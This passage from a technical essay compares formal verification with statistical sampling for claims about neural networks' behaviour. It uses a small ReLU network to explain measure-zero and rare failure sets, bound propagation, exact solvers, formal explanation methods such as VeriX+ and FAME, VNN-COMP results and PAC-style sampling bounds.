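# Formal guarantees and statistical sampling in explanations of learned systems, on measure-zero and rarely seen inputs

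## What can be claimed about a learned system's behaviour on a set of inputs?

A learned system is a function from inputs to outputs whose parameters come from training rather than from a programmer's rules. Neural networks are the best-known kind; boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, are another. A learned system might map a camera image to a braking command, or a loan application to a refusal. We write f(x) for the output of system f on input x. Anyone who can run the system can compute f(x) for a particular x, but it is much harder to establish a general statement about the outputs over many inputs.

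An explanation of a learned system usually makes a claim about a set of inputs. "The car brakes whenever a person is ahead" covers every situation in which a person is ahead, while "The car usually drives slowly when its battery is low" allows exceptions. Bayani and Mitsch (2020), who present the explanation system Fanoos, argue that people need both kinds of claim. For example, it may be critical to guarantee formally that a car always avoids collisions, but enough to know that it usually slows down when its battery is low.

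### A network small enough to check by hand

The difference between the two strengths is easiest to see on a network with two inputs, each a number between 0 and 1:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

ReLU, the "rectified linear unit", is a standard building block of neural networks. It returns its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise. At most one of the two terms in ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) is positive at any input, so the network's output is the distance between x1 and x2, |x1 − x2|. At (0.2, 0.8), the output is 0.6. The weights are chosen for convenience, but the network's structure is ordinary, with one hidden layer of two units. Its possible inputs fill the unit square, which has sides of length 1.

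### One prediction, a region, or the parts inside

Many explanation methods start from a single prediction. In *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, Koriche and Bounia (2026) use the example of a loan model with three inputs (age, income and debt-to-income ratio) that refuses an applicant whose income is below its threshold. Their explanations are small sets of features, here income alone. An explanation is abductive if it is a minimal set of feature values that fixes the prediction whatever the other features are. It is probabilistic if a random applicant with the same income is only very likely to be refused. Both kinds of explanation are claims about the set of all applicants who share that income, even though they explain one prediction. Koriche and Bounia accept the weaker, probabilistic kind because abductive explanations often involve too many features to be useful, and people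 can handle only about four or five interacting variables.

Averaging that probability over applicants drawn at random describes the whole model instead of one decision. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) gives a general definition, in which an explanation of f on a region is a simple model whose error there is close to the smallest error that any candidate model achieves. The explanation is local if the region is a ball around one input, and global if the region is everything relevant to the task. For the small network, the formula x2 − x1 is a perfect local explanation on the square that reaches 0.1 in each direction from (0.2, 0.8). It is a terrible global explanation, because at (1, 0) the network outputs 1 and the formula gives −1. The definition does not specify whether "error" means the worst error on the region or an average, and the paper's experiments measure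 agreement on a sample of inputs.

Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the components inside a network that produce a given behaviour. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires such explanations to be falsifiable, meaning that something could show them wrong. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) makes this precise for circuits, the subsets of a network's components that supposedly drive a behaviour. It holds everything outside the circuit at constant values and requires the circuit's output to stay within a tolerance of the full network's output at every point of a continuous region. Agreement on a finite list of inputs is not enough, because a small change to one of those inputs can break it. In the small network, with the other unit held at 0, the unit ReLU(x2 − x1) reproduces the output for every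 input where x2 is at least x1, but at (0.8, 0.2) it gives 0 instead of 0.6.

### Two forms of claim

All of these explanations contain a claim about some set S of inputs, and the claim can take two forms.

**Universal claim:** for every x in S, P(x, f(x)) holds.

A **statistical claim** is that P(x, f(x)) holds with probability at least 1 − ε when x is drawn at random from distribution D on S.

P is any property you can check from an input and its output. D, the input distribution, describes how likely each input is, and ε (epsilon) is the probability of failure that the claim tolerates. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) use the universal form to define formal verification, the attempt to prove properties of a network mathematically. They point out that a test checks only one input in the set.

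Two claims about the small network will show how the forms behave, with the whole unit square as S:

- **Claim A:** the output is positive.
- **Claim B:** the output is at least 0.0001.

One exception refutes a universal claim. At (0.5, 0.5) the output is 0, so this point is a counterexample to both A and B, and anyone can confirm it by running the network once. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, relies on that check being easy. Each problem pairs a condition on the inputs with a condition on the outputs, and a tool must report that the property holds or that it is violated. The organisers generally do not know the right answer beforehand. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that when tools disagreed, the organisers accepted a claimed violation only if it came with a valid counterexample.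 They ran the network on the submitted input themselves and ignored the output the tool had recorded. A correct answer of either kind earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150.

A report that the property holds for every input in S is harder to check than a report of a counterexample. When S is infinite, no number of passing inputs can prove that the property holds throughout S, so a proof requires a calculation that covers the whole set at once.

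The point (0.5, 0.5) does not refute the statistical versions. A claim that B holds with probability at least 0.999 for inputs drawn uniformly from the square, so that regions of equal area are equally likely, allows one failure in a thousand. It is therefore compatible with one bad point, or with a million found by deliberate search. Refuting it requires showing that the failures together have a probability above ε, here 0.001, either by calculating that probability or by drawing inputs from D and finding more failures than ε can plausibly account for. Drawing inputs cannot refute the claim with certainty, since an unlucky run of draws is always possible.

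A universal claim also needs no distribution over inputs, because a counterexample refutes it even if that input never occurs in practice. A statistical claim has no definite meaning without a distribution. For the same network and property, claim B fails with probability of about 0.0002 if the two inputs are drawn uniformly from the unit square, and with probability 0.75 if they are drawn uniformly from a square of side 0.0002 in the corner at the origin.

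For most real systems nobody can work out the failure probability exactly, so analysts estimate it from a sample, and a second probability comes in because the sample may be unrepresentative. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write the resulting guarantee as

P(err ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

where err is the system's probability of error under D. The quantity 1 − δ (delta) is the confidence level: the probability, over repeated draws of a sample, that the stated bound is correct. So ε is about inputs and δ is about samples. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, an analyst who repeated the whole exercise many times on fresh samples would announce a false bound in at most about one case in twenty. (The letters are not standard across the field. For Hadad and colleagues δ is the tolerance on a circuit's output,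 and for Vorobyov and Ilyushin ε is the radius of a neighbourhood of inputs.)

If one can calculate the probability itself, as with the small network, δ is not needed. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) aim for something close to this for neural networks in general. Their method, in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, computes a range that provably contains the probability of a safe output. Bensalem and colleagues rank a deterministic guarantee (no failures at all) as the strongest, followed by a guarantee about the probability of failure, then a statistical guarantee with both ε and δ. They also think the deterministic kind is infeasible in practice, because the environment of a real system is too uncertain.

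People disagree about which form of claim they should want. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) objects that formal verification treats all violations alike, so a one-pixel change to an image can invalidate an entire region, however isolated the failure is. The objection is fair up to a point. The universal versions of A and B are both false, and so is the claim that the output is at least 0.9, which fails on 99% of the square, yet all three receive the same verdict, "violated".

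The statistical form grades these cases properly, but it has drawbacks. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, warns that probabilistic guarantees may miss rare events and that they rest on assumptions about the input distribution which may not hold in practice. Bensalem and colleagues nevertheless favour measuring safety by probabilities, because they consider the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour too hard to determine precisely in complex systems. Their argument seems right for a car in city traffic, but it is much less convincing for a small network with a few bounded inputs, where one can often find the boundary.

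### Length, area and probability

Comparing failures by size requires a notion of size that works for segments, regions and probabilities, which mathematicians call a measure. *Measure Theory* (Hunter, 2011) defines a measure as a function that gives each set in a suitable collection a number from zero to infinity, under two rules. The empty set gets zero, and the measure of a union of non-overlapping sets is the sum of their measures. The second rule also covers infinitely many sets, as long as they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Length, area and volume are measures, and probability is a measure whose total is 1. Since the unit square has area 1, the probability that a uniform draw from it lands in some part of it is the area of that part.

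Claim B fails where the two inputs differ by less than 0.0001, which is a thin band around the diagonal x1 = x2. The rest of the square is two right-angled triangles with legs of length 0.9999 and a combined area of 0.9999². The band therefore has area 1 − 0.9999² ≈ 0.0002, so on average about one uniform draw in 5,000 lands in it.

Claim A fails only on the diagonal itself. For any n, n squares of side 1/n, placed corner to corner, cover the diagonal. Their total area is n × 1/n² = 1/n, which is 0.001 for a thousand squares. Since n can be as large as one likes, the diagonal's area must be zero, which makes it a measure-zero set. Claim A therefore holds "almost everywhere", meaning everywhere outside a measure-zero set.

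A measure-zero set need not be empty. The diagonal has infinitely many points, and every one is a counterexample to claim A. An event with probability zero can also occur. Ball (2024), in *Measure Theory*, illustrates this with an endless series of coin tosses, where each particular sequence of heads and tails has probability zero but some sequence must occur. This is consistent because the addition rule applies only to outcomes that can be put in a numbered list, and there are too many sequences for that. Likewise, each single point of the square has probability zero under uniform draws, but every draw produces some point. The diagonal as a whole also has probability zero, so a random sample of any finite size will miss it with probability 1.

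A rare set is different again. Its probability is above zero, but too small for an ordinary sample to be likely to hit it. The band of claim B is rare in this sense for someone who draws 100 inputs, and not for someone who draws 100,000. Adding a claim that never fails gives all the cases:

| Claim about the output | Where it fails | Area of that set | Universal claim | Probability that it holds, uniform draws |
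|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is not negative | Nowhere (empty set) | 0 | True | 1 |
| A: it is positive | The diagonal (measure-zero set) | 0 | False | 1 |
| B: it is at least 0.0001 | A band around the diagonal (rare set) | About 0.0002 | False | About 0.9998 |

With enough draws, uniform sampling can distinguish the third row from the first two, but no number of draws can distinguish the first row from the second.

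The same distinctions apply when an explanation fixes some of the inputs. If it fixes x1 at 0.2, the remaining points form a segment, on which size means length. Claim A now fails at one point, x2 = 0.2, which has length zero, and claim B fails on an interval of length 0.0002.

Whether a set has measure zero depends on the measure. Ball gives the example of a measure that puts all its weight on one chosen point, so that point has measure 1 even though its length is zero. Koriche and Bounia work with finitely many possible inputs and assume that each has a probability above zero. The empty set is then the only set of measure zero, and a claim that holds with probability 1 holds for every input. A claim can be false and still be certain to pass any random sample, as claim A is, only if the range of inputs is continuous or the distribution gives some possible inputs zero probability.

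## How can a finite calculation cover every input in a set?

The simplest way to cover infinitely many inputs in a single calculation is interval propagation, which runs the network on ranges instead of single numbers. A lower and an upper bound on each input value define a box of inputs, which is a rectangle for two values and its 784-dimensional equivalent for a 784-pixel image. From these bounds, a program can compute bounds for every unit in the network, layer by layer, until it has bounds on the output.

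### Passing a box through the network

A typical unit adds up its inputs with weights and then applies an activation function such as ReLU. Suppose the sum is w1x1 + w2x2 + b, where w1 is positive, w2 is negative, and each input xi lies between li and ui. The sum is smallest when x1 is at its lower bound and x2 at its upper bound, and largest when these are reversed, so it lies in

[w1l1 + w2u2 + b, w1u1 + w2l2 + b]

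Longer sums work the same way. ReLU is non-decreasing, meaning a larger input never gives a smaller output. It therefore turns an interval [l, u] into [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)], and the same rule works for any other non-decreasing activation.

In the small network, take the box where x1 is between 0 and 0.5 and x2 is between 0.6 and 1, or [0, 0.5] × [0.6, 1] for short:

- x1 − x2 lies in [0 − 1, 0.5 − 0.6] = [−1, −0.1], which ReLU turns into [0, 0].
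- x2 − x1 lies in [0.6 − 0.5, 1 − 0] = [0.1, 1], which ReLU leaves unchanged.
- The output is the sum of the two units, so it lies in [0.1, 1].

The output is at least 0.1 everywhere in the box. This proves claim A (the output is positive) and claim B (it is at least 0.0001) for the whole box, and the proof takes only a few subtractions.

To see why the final interval must contain every output the network can produce on the box, pick any input in the box and follow it through the network. Its coordinates lie within the input bounds, so each sum in the first layer lies within the bounds computed for it, and so does each activation. The same argument then applies to the next layer. Interval propagation is therefore sound, which means that it never declares a false claim proved. (This assumes exact arithmetic. Computers round numbers, and rounding can open small gaps in a proof.)

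The interval may also contain values that the network never produces. On the whole unit square, both differences lie in [−1, 1] and both units in [0, 1], so the output interval is [0, 2], but the true range is [0, 1]. An output of 2 would require x1 to exceed x2 by 1 and x2 to exceed x1 by 1 at the same input, and separate bounds for each unit don't show which values can occur together. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two inputs and two hidden units in which one output has the interval [0.2, 1.7] and a true range of [0.2, 1.4]. The interval is too wide for the same reason, since the input that takes one hidden unit to its maximum of 1.2 leaves the other at 0.2, below its maximum of 0.5.

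An over-approximation is a set that contains every possible output and perhaps others. It can prove a claim but cannot refute one, because a value in the set that violates the claim may never occur. Bounds taken from samples have the opposite weakness. SobolBox, an entrant described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), evaluates the network at well-spread points, searches around the most extreme outputs, and uses the resulting range as its bounds. Any violation it finds is real. But the range lies inside the true one, so it can miss violations, and its developer describes its verdicts that a property holds as "high-confidence but unsound".

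Tighter bounds are available if the program keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. α,β-CROWN, the winner of VNN-COMP 2026, encloses units between linear functions instead of pairs of numbers. For a number s between −1 and 1, ReLU(s) is never above (s + 1)/2, the straight line joining the ends of its graph. Applied to both units of the small network, this gives

f(x1, x2) ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 − x1 + 1)/2 = 1

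The inputs cancel, and the upper bound is exactly right. In larger networks linear bounds are usually still too wide, only less so.

### Splitting the boxes that remain undecided

When the bounds on a box are too wide to settle a claim, the program can cut the box into smaller ones and compute bounds on each. On the unit square, plain intervals gave an upper bound of 2 for the small network's output, which was too high to prove that the output is at most 1. If the program cuts the square into four quarters, the upper bound on each quarter is 1, so four small calculations prove the claim for the whole square.

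For claim A, splitting never ends. Divide the square into an n by n grid of closed squares (squares that include their edges). Along the diagonal lie n of them, and another 2(n − 1) touch it at a corner. On each of these 3n − 2 squares the lower bound is 0, so claim A stays undecided there, while interval propagation proves it on all the others:

| Grid | Squares | Undecided | Share of the area |
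|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 100 | 28 | 28% |
| 100 × 100 | 10,000 | 298 | 2.98% |
| 1,000 × 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,998 | 0.2998% |

The undecided share can be made arbitrarily small, but it never reaches zero, even with tighter bounds. Every undecided square contains a point of the diagonal, where claim A is false, so no sound method can prove the claim for the whole square.

Running the network at the centre of the square would show that the claim is false, since the output at (0.5, 0.5) is 0. Many verification tools look for a counterexample before they compute any bounds. NNV, which placed fifth in 2026, first tries a fixed number of simulated inputs, then fast and loose bounds, then tighter ones, and finally exact analysis. But testing the centre works here only because the diagonal happens to pass through it. Suppose the network computed |x1 − x2 − 1/3| instead. Repeated halving produces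 squares whose corners and centres have coordinates like 3/8 or 5/16, and two such fractions never differ by exactly 1/3. A program that tested only those points, and otherwise relied on bounds, would keep splitting squares forever without finding a counterexample.

Splitting also takes much more computation as the number of inputs grows. Halving the range of every pixel in a 784-pixel image produces 2^784 boxes, about 10^236. Tools therefore split selectively, and sometimes on something other than the inputs. PyRAT, which placed third in 2026, splits input ranges on small problems, but on larger ReLU networks it splits on the units, treating "this unit is on" and "this unit is off" as separate cases. Bounding, splitting whatever is undecided and bounding again is called branch and bound. Ladner and colleagues' report also lists SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that came ninth of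 13. It searches for a counterexample, tries linear bounds, and gives up if neither works.

### Solving the problem exactly

Splitting on whether each ReLU unit is on or off gives a method that always finishes. A ReLU applies one linear rule to positive inputs and another to the rest, so once every unit is fixed as on or off, the whole network is a linear function. The small network equals x1 − x2 where x1 is at least x2, and x2 − x1 elsewhere. A network with k ReLU units has at most 2^k on/off patterns. For each pattern, a linear program (a problem with only linear constraints, for which good algorithms have long existed) can determine exactly whether any input with that pattern violates the claim, so at most 2^k linear programs cover the infinitely many inputs.

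Exact solvers therefore look for a counterexample. For claim A, the query is whether any x1 and x2 between 0 and 1 give an output of 0 or less. Any point on the diagonal does, so the solver returns one. For the shifted network, it would also return a counterexample, such as x1 = 1/3 and x2 = 0. In both cases the counterexamples lie on a line, which has no area, but the solver can still find them because it works with the equations. If the query is instead whether the output can be below 0, the solver finds a contradiction in every case, which proves that the output is never negative.

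Checking all 2^k cases is infeasible for more than a few dozen units, so practical solvers try to rule out many at a time. SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solvers combine a search over yes/no choices with a procedure for checking arithmetic constraints. NeuralSAT, which placed fourth in 2026, works this way. It assigns units to be on or off and checks whether any input is consistent with the assignment. If none is, it records a conflicting combination of choices so that the search does not repeat it.

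Mixed-integer solvers handle the same problem as optimisation, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Gomes and colleagues use a standard encoding. For a unit with input s between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive, it introduces an output y, a variable z that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

y ≥ s, y ≥ 0, y ≤ s − l(1 − z), y ≤ uz

These constraints force y to equal s when z is 1 and 0 when z is 0, so z indicates whether the unit is on. The difficulty of solving the problem depends mostly on the number of such variables.

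Interval propagation also reduces the number of yes/no variables in exact methods. On the box [0, 0.5] × [0.6, 1], the intervals show that ReLU(x1 − x2) is off and ReLU(x2 − x1) is on, so no yes/no variables remain. In their experiments, Gomes and colleagues eliminated between 32% and 68% of these variables with bounds that required very little computation.

### How hard the problem is in general

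No known verification method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier research established that verifying neural networks, including those with ReLU units, is NP-complete. One run of the network is enough to check a proposed counterexample, but finding one, or proving that none exists, is at least as hard as any other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Solvers often do much better than the worst case on the networks people actually train. Still, because the worst case is exponential, a few good results on small networks are weak evidence about larger ones.

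### From verification to explanation

An abductive explanation uses verification to explain a single prediction. A set E of an input's features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the prediction. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set from which no single feature can be removed without making it insufficient.

The deletion algorithm finds such a set:

1. Start with E containing every feature.
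2. Pick a feature that has not had its turn, and let it vary together with all the features already removed.
3. If a solver proves that the prediction still cannot change, remove the feature from E. Otherwise keep it.
4. Repeat until every feature has had one turn.

One pass over the features is enough, because if freeing a feature early on could change the prediction, freeing it later, when more features can vary, could change it too.

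Gomes and colleagues' example shows how bounds can reduce the number of solver calls. Their network has two output classes, and at x1 = 0.7, x2 = 0.2 the scores are 1.4 and 0.4. When x2 varies over its whole range, from 0.2 to 0.5, interval propagation gives a winning score of at least 1.1 and a losing score of at most 1.0. The algorithm can therefore drop x2 without calling the solver. When x1 varies instead, the intervals overlap, so an exact check is necessary.

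In the original definition, the free features can take any value. Most recent work on images lets them move only within a small radius of their original values, because a guarantee that covers every possible background usually requires fixing most of the picture. This limit can make the explanation much smaller. Suppose the small network labels two inputs "far apart" when its output is above 0.5, and we want to explain that label at (0.1, 0.9). If free inputs can take any value from 0 to 1, the explanation has to include both, because either one could move until it equals the other. If they can move by at most 0.1, the output stays at 0.6 or more, so the explanation is empty.

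With a radius of 0.2, the output stays at 0.6 or more when x1 alone varies, so the algorithm drops x1. When both inputs vary, the output can fall to 0.4, at (0.3, 0.7), so the algorithm keeps x2. If it had started with x2, it would have dropped x2 and kept x1. Both answers are correct and minimal, and the order of deletion determines which one the user sees. A user shown only "x2 = 0.9" might wrongly conclude that x1 is irrelevant to the label.

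Minimal explanations can also differ in size. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, give an example with three features. Fixing x1 alone guarantees the prediction, and so does fixing x2 and x3 together, though neither x2 nor x3 is enough alone. The deletion algorithm may return the pair. Finding the smallest explanation is harder than verification, because checking one candidate set is already a full verification problem, and an image of 784 pixels has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations*, say that finding the smallest set usually takes too much computation to be practical, so they compute a minimal one instead.

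### Making the explanations cheaper

Finding even a minimal explanation takes one solver call per feature, and each call may be slow. Wu and colleagues' system, VeriX+, reduces both the number of calls and the size of the explanation. It uses bounds to estimate how much each pixel could affect the prediction by itself, then tries to drop those with the least estimated effect first. On a convolutional network for traffic signs (one that applies the same small filter across an image), this ordering cut the average explanation from 569 pixels to 356. VeriX+ also tests pixels in batches, splitting a batch in half only when it cannot drop the whole batch. This usually takes far fewer calls than testing pixels one at a time, though it would take about one and a half times as many if every pixel mattered. With both changes, the average time on that network fell from 1,898 seconds to 251. When the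 solver cannot decide a query, VeriX+ keeps the pixels being tested, so the guarantee still holds but the explanation may not be minimal.

Bassan and colleagues shrink the network instead. They merge units that behave similarly on the inputs in question, and the smaller network outputs a range that provably contains the original network's output. If a set of pixels is sufficient for the smaller network, it is sufficient for the original. If the check fails, they run the original on the counterexample. If the counterexample changes the original's prediction too, the pixel has to stay. Otherwise the merging was too coarse, so they undo some of it and try again. The method reaches the same explanation as plain deletion in 41% less time on handwritten digits, 36% less on small colour photographs and 56% less on traffic signs. Traffic signs still took an average of 10,235 seconds per image, nearly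 three hours.

FAME, the system of Boumazouza and colleagues, mostly uses linear bounds instead of an exact solver. For each rival class, the bounds limit how far the rival's score can exceed the predicted class's score. This limit is a baseline plus a worst-case contribution from each pixel. If the baseline and the contributions of a batch of pixels add up to zero or less for every rival, the whole batch can vary at once. The contributions are added up because pixels that are harmless individually can be harmful together, as x1 and x2 were at a radius of 0.2. FAME first assumes that only a limited number of pixels vary, which tightens the bounds. It then frees a batch and recomputes the bounds.

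The resulting explanations are sound, but they are minimal only relative to the bounds, so an exact solver might remove more pixels. In Boumazouza and colleagues' averages, FAME produces smaller explanations than VeriX+ for three of four networks, although they say it does so consistently. On the fully connected traffic-sign network, FAME's explanations average 333 pixels against 313 for VeriX+, but take 5 seconds instead of 56.

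The typical results below are averages for the same kind of guarantee, in which the listed pixels stay fixed and the others vary within a small radius. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 of small colour photographs and GTSRB of German traffic signs.

| Method | Network | Pixels fixed | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX+ (Wu and colleagues) | MNIST, fully connected | 180 of 784 | 28 seconds |
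| VeriX+ (Wu and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, convolutional | 554 of 1,024 | 371 seconds |
| Merging units (Bassan and colleagues) | MNIST | 204 of 784 | limit of 100 seconds |
| FAME (Boumazouza and colleagues) | GTSRB, convolutional | 322 | 7 seconds |
| FAME, recursive stage (Boumazouza and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, ResNet-2B | 548 of 1,024 | 32 minutes |

The rows can't be used as a ranking because the computers, radii and selection of images differ. When Boumazouza and colleagues ran VeriX+ themselves on the fully connected MNIST network, they got an average of 280 pixels, not 180.

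These networks are very small. The MNIST network in the first row has two hidden layers of ten units each and about 8,000 parameters. ResNet-2B has over 100,000 parameters, and VeriX+ with its exact solver ran out of time or memory on it. FAME's recursive stage freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels, but its full pipeline freed an average of only 241, leaving more than three quarters of the image fixed.

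I think the sizes are as much of a problem as the times. A list of 554 pixels is too long for anyone to keep in mind at once. Highlighting the pixels in a picture makes them easier to take in, but a region covering half the image does little to explain why the network gave the image its label. The calculation does prove that no change to the pixels outside the region, within the stated radius, could have changed the prediction.

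*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) presents ViTaX, which produces much shorter lists with a different meaning. The user names a dangerous alternative class, such as a 60 km/h sign when the image shows a stop sign. ViTaX ranks the pixels by their influence on that alternative, then finds the longest list of top-ranked pixels that can all vary within the radius, with every other pixel fixed, without the alternative scoring higher than the correct class. Adding pixels to the list can only make a change of class easier, so a binary search finds the limit in about ten solver calls for a 784-pixel image.

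We can learn very little by comparing the lengths of ViTaX and VeriX feature lists, because a short list is a strong guarantee in VeriX and a weak one in ViTaX. VeriX, the predecessor of VeriX+, proves that the prediction stays the same when any features outside its list change. ViTaX proves only that changing the features on its list cannot switch the prediction to one particular alternative. On a traffic-sign network, ViTaX listed 31 features on average in 47 seconds, while VeriX listed 765 in 1,536 seconds, and Wang and colleagues count the shorter list as an advantage.

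Wang and colleagues also applied ViTaX to networks of up to 693,802 parameters, in about a minute per image. For these they used CP-Star, a component from a paper on probabilistic robustness analysis. The guarantees for the larger networks therefore appear to be statistical, and I would not count them as proofs.

### How far proofs reach today

Verifying a single property is easier than building an explanation, which requires many such proofs, and it can be done on larger networks. The field is moving quickly. VNN-COMP 2026 had 13 tools and 30 sets of benchmark problems, up from 8 teams and 25 sets in the 2025 competition that Kaulen and colleagues describe. The 2026 problems consisted of 3,618 instances, each with its own network, property and time limit. The developers of Vibecheck, which came second, made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

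The largest network on the 2026 list, the image classifier VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. It has 18 instances, with an average of 20 minutes for each. Being on the list means only that someone proposed the problem, and no tool has necessarily solved it. Parameter counts can also be a misleading measure of difficulty. One set of image-generating networks reaches 68 million parameters, but its properties let only five inputs vary. Vision transformers share their basic design with language models, and the networks in the set devoted to them have at most 76,000 parameters, but transformers also appear in two other sets, including the image-generating one.

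VeriX+ comes closest of the explanation methods to handling a language model, with a test on a small transformer that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. It took 37 seconds per review and fixed 15 tokens (words or pieces of words) on average, though Wu and colleagues left out reviews whose explanations had 50 tokens or more. The proof covers small shifts in the lists of numbers that represent the other words, but not the replacement of those words with different ones, which is what most people would want to know about.

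Frontier models are far too large for this kind of calculation. Their developers mostly keep the sizes secret, but OpenAI's GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters in 2020. That is more than a thousand times the size of VGGNet16 and about 20 million times the size of the MNIST network that VeriX+ explains in half a minute. Wu and colleagues say their method does not yet scale to large language models, which they attribute to the inherent complexity of the problem.

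## How much does a sample of inputs establish?

Sampling only requires the ability to run the system, so it works on models that are far too large for a proof. An analyst draws n inputs independently from the input distribution D, runs the system on each, and counts the failures. Let p be the unknown probability that the claim fails on a random input. One draw avoids the failures with probability 1 − p, so all n draws avoid them with probability

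(1 − p)^n

Suppose 1,000 draws produce no failures. If p were 0.01, a sample that clean would turn up only about four times in 100,000. If p were 0.001, it would turn up 37% of the time, so the sample does little to rule that value out. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean sample has a probability of exactly 0.05. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. For 1,000 clean draws the bound is 0.3%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995 clean draws in total.

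Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when nobody in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 patients, but warns that observing no events does not show that a drug is harmless. The bound is also not an estimate of p, since even a system that never fails gets an upper bound of 3% from 100 clean draws. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that using the bound to assign frequencies can make some unobserved side effects look more common than they are.

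### When the sample contains failures

The same reasoning works if k of the n draws fail. The exact binomial bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of 0.05:

Σ C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05, summing over i from 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n draws fail. When k = 0, only one term remains and the equation reduces to the one above.

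Hoeffding's inequality gives a cruder bound with a simpler formula. If p̂ is the share of draws that failed, the probability that p exceeds p̂ by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ, the tolerated probability of a misleading sample, gives

p ≤ p̂ + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

The two bounds differ most when failures are rare:

| Failures in 1,000 draws | Exact 95% upper bound | Hoeffding's 95% upper bound |
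|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 3.9% |
| 1 | 0.47% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 4.9% |
| 500 | 53% | 54% |

Hoeffding's margin is the same in every row because it allows for the worst case, where p is near one half and the count varies most from sample to sample. With Hoeffding's bound, an analyst would need about 1.5 million clean draws, instead of 2,995, to show that a claim fails on at most 0.1% of inputs.

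Hoeffding's inequality is more general because it applies to the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, not only to counts of failures. The average output of the small network over the unit square is 1/3, and 1,000 draws will estimate it to within 0.043 with at least 95% confidence. The margin is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many draws.

### Bounding failures without finding them

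Claim B, that the small network's output is at least 0.0001, fails on a band with an area of about 0.0002. The probability that 1,000 uniform draws all miss the band is

(1 − 0.0002)^1000 ≈ 0.82

A 95% chance of hitting it at least once takes about 15,000 draws. (Importance sampling, which draws more often from suspect regions, can do better.)

The statistical bound is still correct if the sample misses the band. After 1,000 clean draws, the analyst would report that claim B fails on at most 0.3% of inputs, and the true figure is 0.02%. But the analyst would be wrong to conclude that claim B has no counterexamples. The sample is very weak evidence for that, because it would probably have been clean whether or not the band existed.

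For claim A, that the output is positive, the failure probability p is zero, so even a billion draws would all pass with probability 1. As n grows, the bound 3/n approaches p, but the output is still not positive for every input.

### Why the size of the input does not matter

None of these formulas contains the number of input variables, because the derivation used only whether each draw failed. So 2,995 clean draws give the same bound whether the input is two numbers, a 784-pixel image or a page of text, although each run takes longer on a bigger system. Sampling's main advantage over methods that divide up the input space is that the number of runs needed doesn't grow with the number of input variables.

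Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, describe how test runs can support a guarantee without exceptions. The analyst places the test points on a grid and uses a Lipschitz constant, a known limit on how fast the function can change, to cover the gaps between them. For the small network, the analyst can divide the unit square into 10,000 squares of side 0.01 and run the network at each centre. Within a square, neither input is more than 0.005 from its value at the centre, so the output differs from the output at the centre by at most 0.01. The largest output at any centre is 0.99, which proves that the output never exceeds 1.

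The same spacing with ten inputs would take 100^10 runs, or 10^20. The analyst also has to know the Lipschitz constant, which they cannot determine from a finite set of runs without further assumptions.

Random sampling requires independent draws. Consecutive frames from one drive mostly show the same road in the same weather, so 1,000 of them do not count as 1,000 draws. Samari and colleagues explain that for systems that change over time, each draw typically has to come from a separate run, which can be slow, costly and disruptive outside a simulator.

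The draws must also come from the distribution the claim is about. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) explains that rare inputs do little damage to a statistical score because an input that is unlikely to appear in the sample is equally unlikely to appear in use, provided the distribution stays the same. It also shows that doing well under every possible distribution is equivalent to doing well on every input. Claim A, for example, holds with probability 1 under uniform draws but always fails under a distribution that puts all its weight on (0.5, 0.5).

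### One probability inside another

Each of these bounds guarantees, with confidence 1 − δ over samples, that the probability of failure on a new input is at most ε. Learning theorists call such guarantees "probably approximately correct" (PAC), where "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε. Samari and colleagues trace the framework to Valiant (1984). The guarantee holds for any distribution, as long as the sample and the future inputs both come from it.

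The two parameters have very different costs. For a claim fixed in advance and a clean sample, the number of draws needed is roughly

n ≈ ln(1/δ) / ε

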